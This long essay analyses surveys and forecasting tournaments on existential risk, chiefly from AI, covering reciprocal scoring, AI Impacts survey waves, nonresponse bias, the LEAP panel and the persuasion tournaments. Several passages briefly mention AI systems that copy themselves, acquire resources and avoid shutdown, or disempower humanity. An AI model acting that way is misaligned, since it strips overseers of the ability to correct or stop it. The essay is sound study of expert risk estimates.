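But people can converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three match. Any of the three answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing once the others have settled on it. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, only 500 million remains stable. But they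 must also believe that everyone who does the modelling will reach the same answer. That is a lot to assume about AI, because people who have studied the danger for years disagree widely.

Forecasters can also game the system or be lazy. The paper suggests keeping team membership anonymous, watching how people reason, and rewarding good written explanations, which is sensible enough. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't is a harder problem, because she would earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the median moves only if whoever finds it can convince a good part of the team.

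The most serious objection is that reciprocal scoring pays people to guess the consensus. The paper's own model shows when this happens. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth with weight α and about being close to the others' average with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best forecast is then

*f* = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

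Suppose a survey pays a prize for answers close to those of the other respondents, and a researcher wants both to win it and to report what she believes. If she believes 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and gives the two aims equal weight, she should write 6%. If winning the prize matters three times as much to her as reporting her belief, she should write 4%. The more the organisers pay, the further her answer moves from what she believes.

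Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that each forecaster gets an independent, unbiased piece of evidence and has no other reason to think the others will differ from her. Her estimate of their average then equals her estimate of the truth, so the two aims never conflict. This assumption may be reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price. But a researcher who puts extinction at 10% usually knows that most forecasters put it lower, so reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to hide the disagreement that a survey should find.

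The best evidence for the method comes from questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, the paper's team asked 1,284 people (after exclusions) to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, stock prices and oil prices. It told one randomly chosen group that the five people closest to the truth would win $100 each, and a second group that the prizes would go to the five people closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery. The team also asked 17 superforecasters the same questions and rewarded them for accuracy. Everyone gave a median forecast and a range of percentiles around it. Errors in the table are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average.

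| What the group was paid for | Error of median forecasts | Error of full range | Minutes spent (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Closeness to the truth (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On median forecasts, people paid to match the superforecasters did practically as well as people paid to match the actual outcomes, and both groups beat the control group. On the full range, those paid to match the superforecasters did somewhat worse than those paid to match outcomes (p = 0.03), but still better than the control group. So paying people to predict a skilled panel's forecasts can make them take about as much care as paying them to be right.

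This was a fairly easy test of the method, however. The participants predicted the answers of a panel that was itself rewarded for accuracy, so their own rewards still depended indirectly on the truth. In a forecast of extinction, each group would be paid only for matching the other, and no outcome would correct either of them. People could also reasonably expect superforecasters to do well on quantities less than four weeks away, but no one has shown that they are accurate about 2100. In the paper's second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how much various policies would reduce COVID-19 deaths, and the teams largely converged. Since they were rewarded for agreeing, their convergence is weak evidence that they were right, though the paper argues that their rankings hold up in hindsight.

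Karger and colleagues report in the journal article that the participants in the institute's tournament who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried others would be over the long run. They may have assumed that others shared their view. If so, reciprocal scoring would get nearly honest answers from them only because they misjudged everyone else, and would get less honest answers from people who knew they were in a minority.

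The tournament dealt with this by asking for several numbers. On long-range questions, participants gave their own estimates, which were unpaid, and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, which could earn them money. The institute has mainly reported the unpaid estimates. These show what people were willing to say when they were rewarded neither for honesty nor for agreeing with anyone. A participant who believes 10% and expects others to say 2% can give both numbers, and a reader can see the disagreement that a single reciprocally scored answer would have hidden.

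## What surveys of researchers have found

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, asked people at its conference on global catastrophic risks how likely various disasters were to wipe out humanity before 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the median answers: 19% for extinction from any cause, 5% for AI smarter than humans, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The respondents attended the conference because they already took such risks seriously, and it is not known how people who didn't attend would have answered.

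Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed a more technical population in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, including conference participants and the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The average among the most-cited authors was 8%.

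AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the last wave in September 2026.

Other surveys went to people who work on AI risk. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, and 75 responded. Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people he contacted. Another survey, in February 2026, covered people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 respondents agreed to make their answers public.

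| Respondents | Fielded | Invited | Replied | Event and deadline | Median | Mean or spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference attendees, Oxford | July 2008 | – | – | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 19% | – |
| Four groups of AI researchers (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | 549 | 31% | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI | – | Mean 18% |
| Authors at two AI conferences (AI Impacts) | 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, "e.g. human extinction" | 5% | – |
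| Authors at two AI conferences (AI Impacts) | 2022 | About 4,300 | 17% | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no deadline | 5% | – |
| Authors at six AI venues (AI Impacts) | 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | Same as 2022 | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90% from 0% to 70% |
| Authors at six AI venues (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | Same as 2022 | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
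| AI safety and governance researchers (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett) | Published 2021 | 135 | 56% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 10% | – |
| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger) | 2021 | About 117 | 38% | Future "drastically" less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | 30% | – |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | – | – | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Mean 34% |
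| Audience at Harvard | March 2026 | – | – | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if development continues unimpeded | 40–60% band | Mean 50.5% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Standing panel | – | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2050 | 2% | – |

The medians range from 2% to about 50%, but almost all of these groups answered different questions. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged between surveys, so its series is the easiest place to start.

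### What AI researchers said up to 2023

In the 2016 wave, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave probabilities for five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad.

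These medians add up to only 80%, even though each person's credences should add up to 100%. A median doesn't reflect how far the highest answers lie above it, so the total misses credence from people who put most of theirs on one outcome. The widely cited 5% fairly describes the researcher in the middle of the ranking, but it gives little information about the most worried researchers.

Researchers' answers in 2023 varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 replies to the general question about extinction or disempowerment and found a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since the lower half of the answers lay between 0% and 5%, the upper half must have averaged between 27% and 32%, about six times the median. A headline that "AI researchers think there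 is a 5% chance" therefore leaves out how much the respondents disagreed.

Many respondents also took both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the first report on the 2023 survey, found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

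### The wave of December 2024

The fullest press account of the AI Impacts survey is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at those venues.

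On the general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that, across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median is therefore about 10%, and the upper quartile (the value that a quarter of respondents reach or exceed) is about 25%.

The pooled figure combines answers to the three versions of the question, all of which cover permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of AI researchers see at least a 25% chance of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some write-in comments suggest the share may be low.

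The doubled median probably overstates the change in opinion. When most answers are round numbers, a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median, as with the change of wording in the 2023 survey. The mean rose by 2.1 percentage points. If half the 1,489 respondents got the general question, roughly as in 2023, and their answers were as spread out as before, that rise is about two standard errors. This is borderline evidence of a real change, even before accounting for the different people each wave reaches and the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10%.

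Expectations about timing have moved much more. The year by which researchers in aggregate gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. For the automation of every occupation, it was still 2098. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. These results are consistent, because the question about bad outcomes has no deadline and AI can arrive sooner without being more dangerous. But anyone who thinks faster development makes AI riskier, as LEAP's experts apparently do, would have expected the median to rise as the date moved earlier.

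Respondents also rated how concerned people should be about various developments over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 83% chose substantial or extreme concern for false information such as deepfakes, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These results are fairly consistent with RAi's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey that newspapers have used to argue the opposite case. In that survey, only 3% of researchers named existential threat as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

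That survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had more than 4,000 respondents but a response rate of 4%. Its organisers asked an open question about people's main concern, and someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening. The combination is slightly strange, because a 10% chance of the end of humanity would normally outweigh almost any other worry. Some respondents who write 10% may not act or feel as though they believe it.

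AI Impacts criticises the rival survey for excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires. Its own 2024 wave dropped 472 of 2,052 replies, or 23%. AI Impacts may well have had better reasons, but in both cases readers have to trust the organisers' judgment about who belonged in the sample.

### Newer polls, and a poll of machines

The December 2024 data were well over a year old when they were published, and AI changed a great deal in the meantime. No newer survey is as large. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

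About 10% of the same researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. This figure is a share of people, unlike AI Impacts' 10%, which is a probability. If all 103 had believed in a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of great benefits, presumably none would have chosen "extremely negative".

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American leadership in AI. This result doesn't show how large they think the risk is, because someone who would tolerate a 0.1% risk and estimates it at 0.2% gives the same answer as someone who would tolerate 20% and estimates it at 40%.

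Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' had. This agreement may not be strong support for the 2024 median, because the models learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of the explanations they gave referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgment. More expensive models gave higher figures, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom, so they aren't all repeating one number, but it's hard to know how to interpret the difference.

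### What the people who didn't reply might have said

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. How much could they change the result?

The worst case is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of invited people who didn't answer, and suppose all of them would have given lower figures than anybody who did. The median of everyone invited is then the value at the following percentile of the answers received:

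(0.5 − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

Suppose a share *m* of the researchers surveyed did not answer. If they would all have given lower figures than those who did, the true median is the value at quantile (0.5 − *m*) / (1 − *m*) of the answers received. If they would all have given higher figures, it is the value at quantile 0.5 / (1 − *m*). With 5% missing, the true median lies between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the answers, so the missing answers hardly matter. Once more than half are missing, the first expression is negative and the second exceeds 1, so the true median could be anything.

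Of the surveys in the table with known response rates, only Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's passes this test. In that survey, 60 of 135 people did not answer, so the median of the whole group must lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest of the 75 answers. For AI Impacts' 2024 wave, we can say only that between 4% and 96% of the people invited would have put the risk at 10% or more.

Nobody thinks the truth is near either extreme. With milder selection, if researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 51% among respondents would correspond to 34% of the people invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, the figure would be 26%. In either case the real median would be below 10%, and the apparent doubling since 2023 could be due to a change in who replied. But a large minority of AI researchers would still think there is at least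 a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction, which is the more important finding and holds even with quite a lot of bias.

AI Impacts has some evidence, mostly from its 2023 survey, that selection bias was mild. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders so that people without strong views would also take part. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about human extinction had put sceptics off, more of them would probably have quit when they reached those questions.

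AI Impacts also compared groups that replied at different rates. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate, if anything, reduced the overall figure.

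People who work on AI safety probably replied more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of these respondents had answered above the median and AI Impacts had excluded them, the new median would have been at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%.

Grace's best argument is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. These people didn't fill in a questionnaire because they were alarmed by superhuman AI, so I think this is good evidence that activists aren't responsible for the figure. But it also makes the figure less impressive, because if researchers who have barely considered the question give much the same answer as those who have studied it, the answer doesn't depend much on study.

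Critics have suspected the survey's organisers of bias, as well as its respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 wave alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. Critics of the movement say its interest in speculative futures draws attention away from present-day discrimination and loss of privacy. This complaint about priorities could be right even if every number in the survey were accurate. Grace responds to the suspicion that AI Impacts wants to please its funders by saying that much of the money goes to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it.

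The audience for a talk at Harvard in March 2026 knew the topic and chose to come. Kestin and Soares asked them an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question before the talk, and the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Besides self-selection, they list several possible reasons for the difference: a different population, the added assumption that AI development continues unimpeded, answers in bands, and more than two years of progress in AI.

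Self-selection alone could explain most of the audience's high estimate of the risk, just as it can fill a research field with worried people. If one person in ten at a university puts the risk at 40% or more, and they are ten times as likely as the others to attend, the audience's median will be at least 40%, even if the median for the whole university is 2%.

### What the specialists' higher figures mean

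People who work on AI risk gave medians of 10%, 30% and 25% in the three surveys. The lowest equals the 2024 median for ordinary AI researchers, so specialists don't always give higher figures.

Bensinger's 30% concerns the broadest event, a future drastically less valuable than it might have been, which could still have billions of people living comfortably in it. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was surprised that the 30% was about the fourth highest of roughly 15 estimates from various sources, since one would expect the average of 44 people to be nearer the middle. The same commenter had correctly predicted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give much higher figures than everyone else. With a sample this small, the median depends noticeably on how many people from one institute reply.

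The summit survey's question is closer to AI Impacts' and includes a deadline, which should lower the answers. They were still higher, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Greater knowledge or self-selection among the respondents could explain this.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had given the social impacts of superhuman AI a lot or a great deal of thought gave risk estimates similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. So among people recruited in the same way and asked the same question, more thought went with only a little more worry. The much larger gap between ordinary researchers and summit attendees must come from something else. It could be years of full-time study, which "a great deal of thought" doesn't capture, or who gets invited to such a summit.

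The specialist surveys show that the people who know the proposed safety measures best are not, on the whole, reassured by them. This would matter even if they had all been worried when they entered the field. But the surveys can't show that 25% is a better estimate of the risk than 10%, because nobody has measured how worried these people were before they started.

### A standing panel

Most of these surveys question a group only once, but LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters also take part, and the general public serves as a comparison group. At its launch the panel had 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy or at think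 tanks.

When the median moves between two AI Impacts waves, it is unclear whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers replied. With a panel, organisers can compare the same person's answers over time, though people who drop out can still distort the result. Near-term questions also let organisers check who was right. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Median forecasts for the end of 2026 were close, at 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Their median forecasts for the year it would reach eight hours were much further apart, at 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively.

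Some of LEAP's published figures are easy to misread. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* led the institute to correct its wording of an early result on the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Under the corrected wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but also certain that 23% of panelists would call it rapid, would give the same answer. The institute asks the question this way because people may disagree about which scenario came true. Deaths are easier to count, although people could still disagree about whether AI caused them.

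LEAP's ninth-wave figures, 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050, are much lower than those in the MIT Delphi study, where Saeri and colleagues reported a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 for many separate AI risks. But in the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

A rough calculation brings the two panels much closer. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If that danger were constant from mid-2026 to the end of 2050, it would be about 4% a year, or roughly 15% by September 2030. The Delphi experts' averages for the five most severe risks ran from 12.8% to 21.5%. The events don't match exactly, since 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million and the Delphi experts rated each risk separately. Still, one person could, without contradiction, expect expensive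 AI disasters fairly soon and think it very unlikely that AI will kill 800 million people.

The LEAP and AI Impacts results are harder to reconcile, because each survey's question covers outcomes that the other's excludes. Only AI Impacts' question covers an AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless. A pandemic made with AI's help that killed a billion people before civilisation recovered would count only under LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave 5% by 2100, and AI Impacts' researchers gave 10% with no deadline. The difference could come from disempowerment without mass death, from the years after 2100, or from real disagreement.

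### Nuclear war, pandemics and the vacuum

Surveys about other hazards are rarer. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study in which the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. A 2025 study by the institute asked about epidemics that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

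At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 20 years is about 6%, and at 1.5% a year it is 26%. The lower figure is close to the nuclear experts' 5%, but the nuclear threshold is a hundred times as many deaths, so the similarity doesn't show that experts consider the two dangers equal.

Few of these people were asked about extinction. The 2022 forecasting tournament did ask, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* collects the answers of about 160 participants, leaving out those who answered exactly zero. It gives them as annual risks. Converted back to totals for 2023 to 2100, they look like this:

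| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% |
| AI | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.00002% | 0.005% | 1% |

The 95th percentile estimate is more than 5,000 times the 5th for nuclear war and nearly 400,000 times for AI. For natural hazards the ratio is about 66,000, even though scientists have a geological record of them. Rounding must explain some of this spread, since anyone who answered 1% for the natural risk gave a figure 200 times the median.

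Physicists ought to be better placed to judge vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state, which would destroy everything it reached at close to the speed of light. They have a well-tested theory, though it can't settle every question about the vacuum's stability. In a 2025 survey, 20 of the 105 physicists approached replied. With 81% missing, the worst-case calculation gives no bound on the median. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, a view shared by five of them might be held by anywhere from 9% to 49% of the profession.

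## When experts and forecasters argue and still disagree

Most of these surveys collected answers from people who hadn't heard one another's reasons. If they talked for long enough, some of their disagreement might disappear, leaving a single informed view for the reader to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice recruited people to try this.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI, 15 on general long-run risks, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. Some summaries swap the two totals. One that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its introduction, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

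*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone on 59 questions, many of which had several deadlines. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued and revised again. Finally, participants saw what the other teams had predicted and why, and could revise one last time. Nobody had to agree with their team at any stage.

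The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, for predicting other participants' answers to the long-range questions, and for written reasons that persuaded people. The table shows the median final forecasts for 2100. For individual hazards, the last column covers only specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
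| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |

The extinction questions also counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. It's easy to mistake the 6% and 1% for estimates of the risk from AI, as Karger himself did at one point in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

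Karger and colleagues report that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the resources needed to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could use biological or nuclear weapons or something nobody has invented yet, and might only need to succeed once.

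The size of the disagreement depends on how one measures it. The institute compared the groups in percentage points and found them furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, though, the gap is almost the same for extinction from either cause. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The ratio may be far larger for biology. Clancy, a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, converted the forecasts into yearly risks from new biotechnology and estimated that the experts' figure for extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'.

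Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, since it also brings forward the day when terrorists can design viruses. In one version of his model, a reader who trusts the experts should not want science to go faster if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while one who trusts the superforecasters would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but doesn't claim that the tournament settled the matter.

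The disagreement mattered less for some other decisions. Both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first, but only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

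One participant later complained that by the time superforecasters and experts were talking to each other, everyone was tired. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who worried that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

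The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That closed about a fifth of the gap, but the arguments didn't cause all of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

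The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

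It's possible to work out what they should think if it doesn't happen. People can't consistently expect to become more worried, because they would then have reason to be more worried already. So the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal their present one. If *x* is their estimate after a "no",

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.09%. A "no" would barely move the sceptics, who expect it anyway, although it would reassure the concerned group. Even a "yes" would take the sceptics only to 1%, so the two sides can't get much closer unless the concerned side comes down.

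The institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, this question would narrow the gap by about 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is a larger effect than it sounds. At least half of the people on each side found some question 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In the institute's illustration, someone who now puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%. Several such questions together might resolve much more of the disagreement, but nobody knows how much, because their answers are probably correlated.

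But the sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would have been moved most by progress in alignment research and by whether major powers went to war, perhaps because they thought a war would set off a crash programme in AI. The sceptics would have been moved more by new lethal technologies, or by an AI doing something harmful to gain power. Neither side expected AI's near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly, to change its mind much.

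### Agreement further ahead

Both groups expected "powerful AI", better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, to arrive by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). Both also saw a substantial chance (30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years.

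When Rodriguez discussed the results with Karger, she took this to mean that the two sides only disagree about when things will go wrong. I think that is partly right, but the thousand-year question also covered many more outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe. Either they expect the danger to grow over the centuries, or most of their 30% is for outcomes that humanity could survive.

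But timing clearly matters. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI fit this too, since the relative gap between the groups narrowed at later dates. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

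In a survey after the tournament, people estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, compared with 2% and 0.225% when the same people had made no such assumption. The assumption therefore reduced the ratio between the two medians only from about nine to six. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 reduced it to just over two. These figures come from only 20 or so experts, but they suggest that the groups disagreed less about when such AI would arrive than about how quickly things could go wrong afterwards.

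The two sides in 2023 also disagreed on questions that had little to do with dates: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Many sceptics nevertheless found their own risk estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

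### What would have made them agree

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, writes that the most puzzling scientific question about the tournament is why rational people, paid to persuade each other, did not converge after exchanging millions of words. This is puzzling partly because of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the theorem is that rational Bayesians must have identical posteriors if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality. A prior is a credence before the evidence comes in, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

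The theorem applies even when people have different evidence. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned researcher started with the same beliefs, and he trusts her reasoning. When she puts the risk at 25%, he can infer that she must have seen something alarming, even if she can't explain it. He should raise his estimate, and she should lower hers on hearing his. If they keep exchanging and revising their estimates, they can't end up both knowing that they still disagree.

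A difference in knowledge seems to be part of why the two groups started apart, but it shouldn't have been enough to keep them apart. Field found that people who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. But if the sceptics had merely been uninformed, 80 hours of reading and argument ought to have moved them by more than 0.02 percentage points. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they don't seem to have had very different expectations for the next few years. The groups could still differ in the kind of knowledge that people pick up only by working in a field for years, which an 80-hour project can't rule out.

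Weak engagement explains the persistent disagreement in the tournament better than in its sequel. Tournament participants recalled waiting a week or more for replies, reading hastily written notes, and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Nobody had to post anything once the teams had merged, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People may therefore have seen one another's forecasts without learning much about the reasons for them. The sequel, a smaller project, fixed many of these problems, but the groups still hardly changed their forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. There is also no evidence that it wouldn't have, but anyone who still blames weak engagement has to claim that people need much more than two weeks of full-time work to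 understand the case for or against AI risk.

The theorem also assumes that everyone reasons well, which group loyalty could prevent. One tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. In 2023, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That might be tribalism, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would take their peers' change of mind as a sign of important new information.

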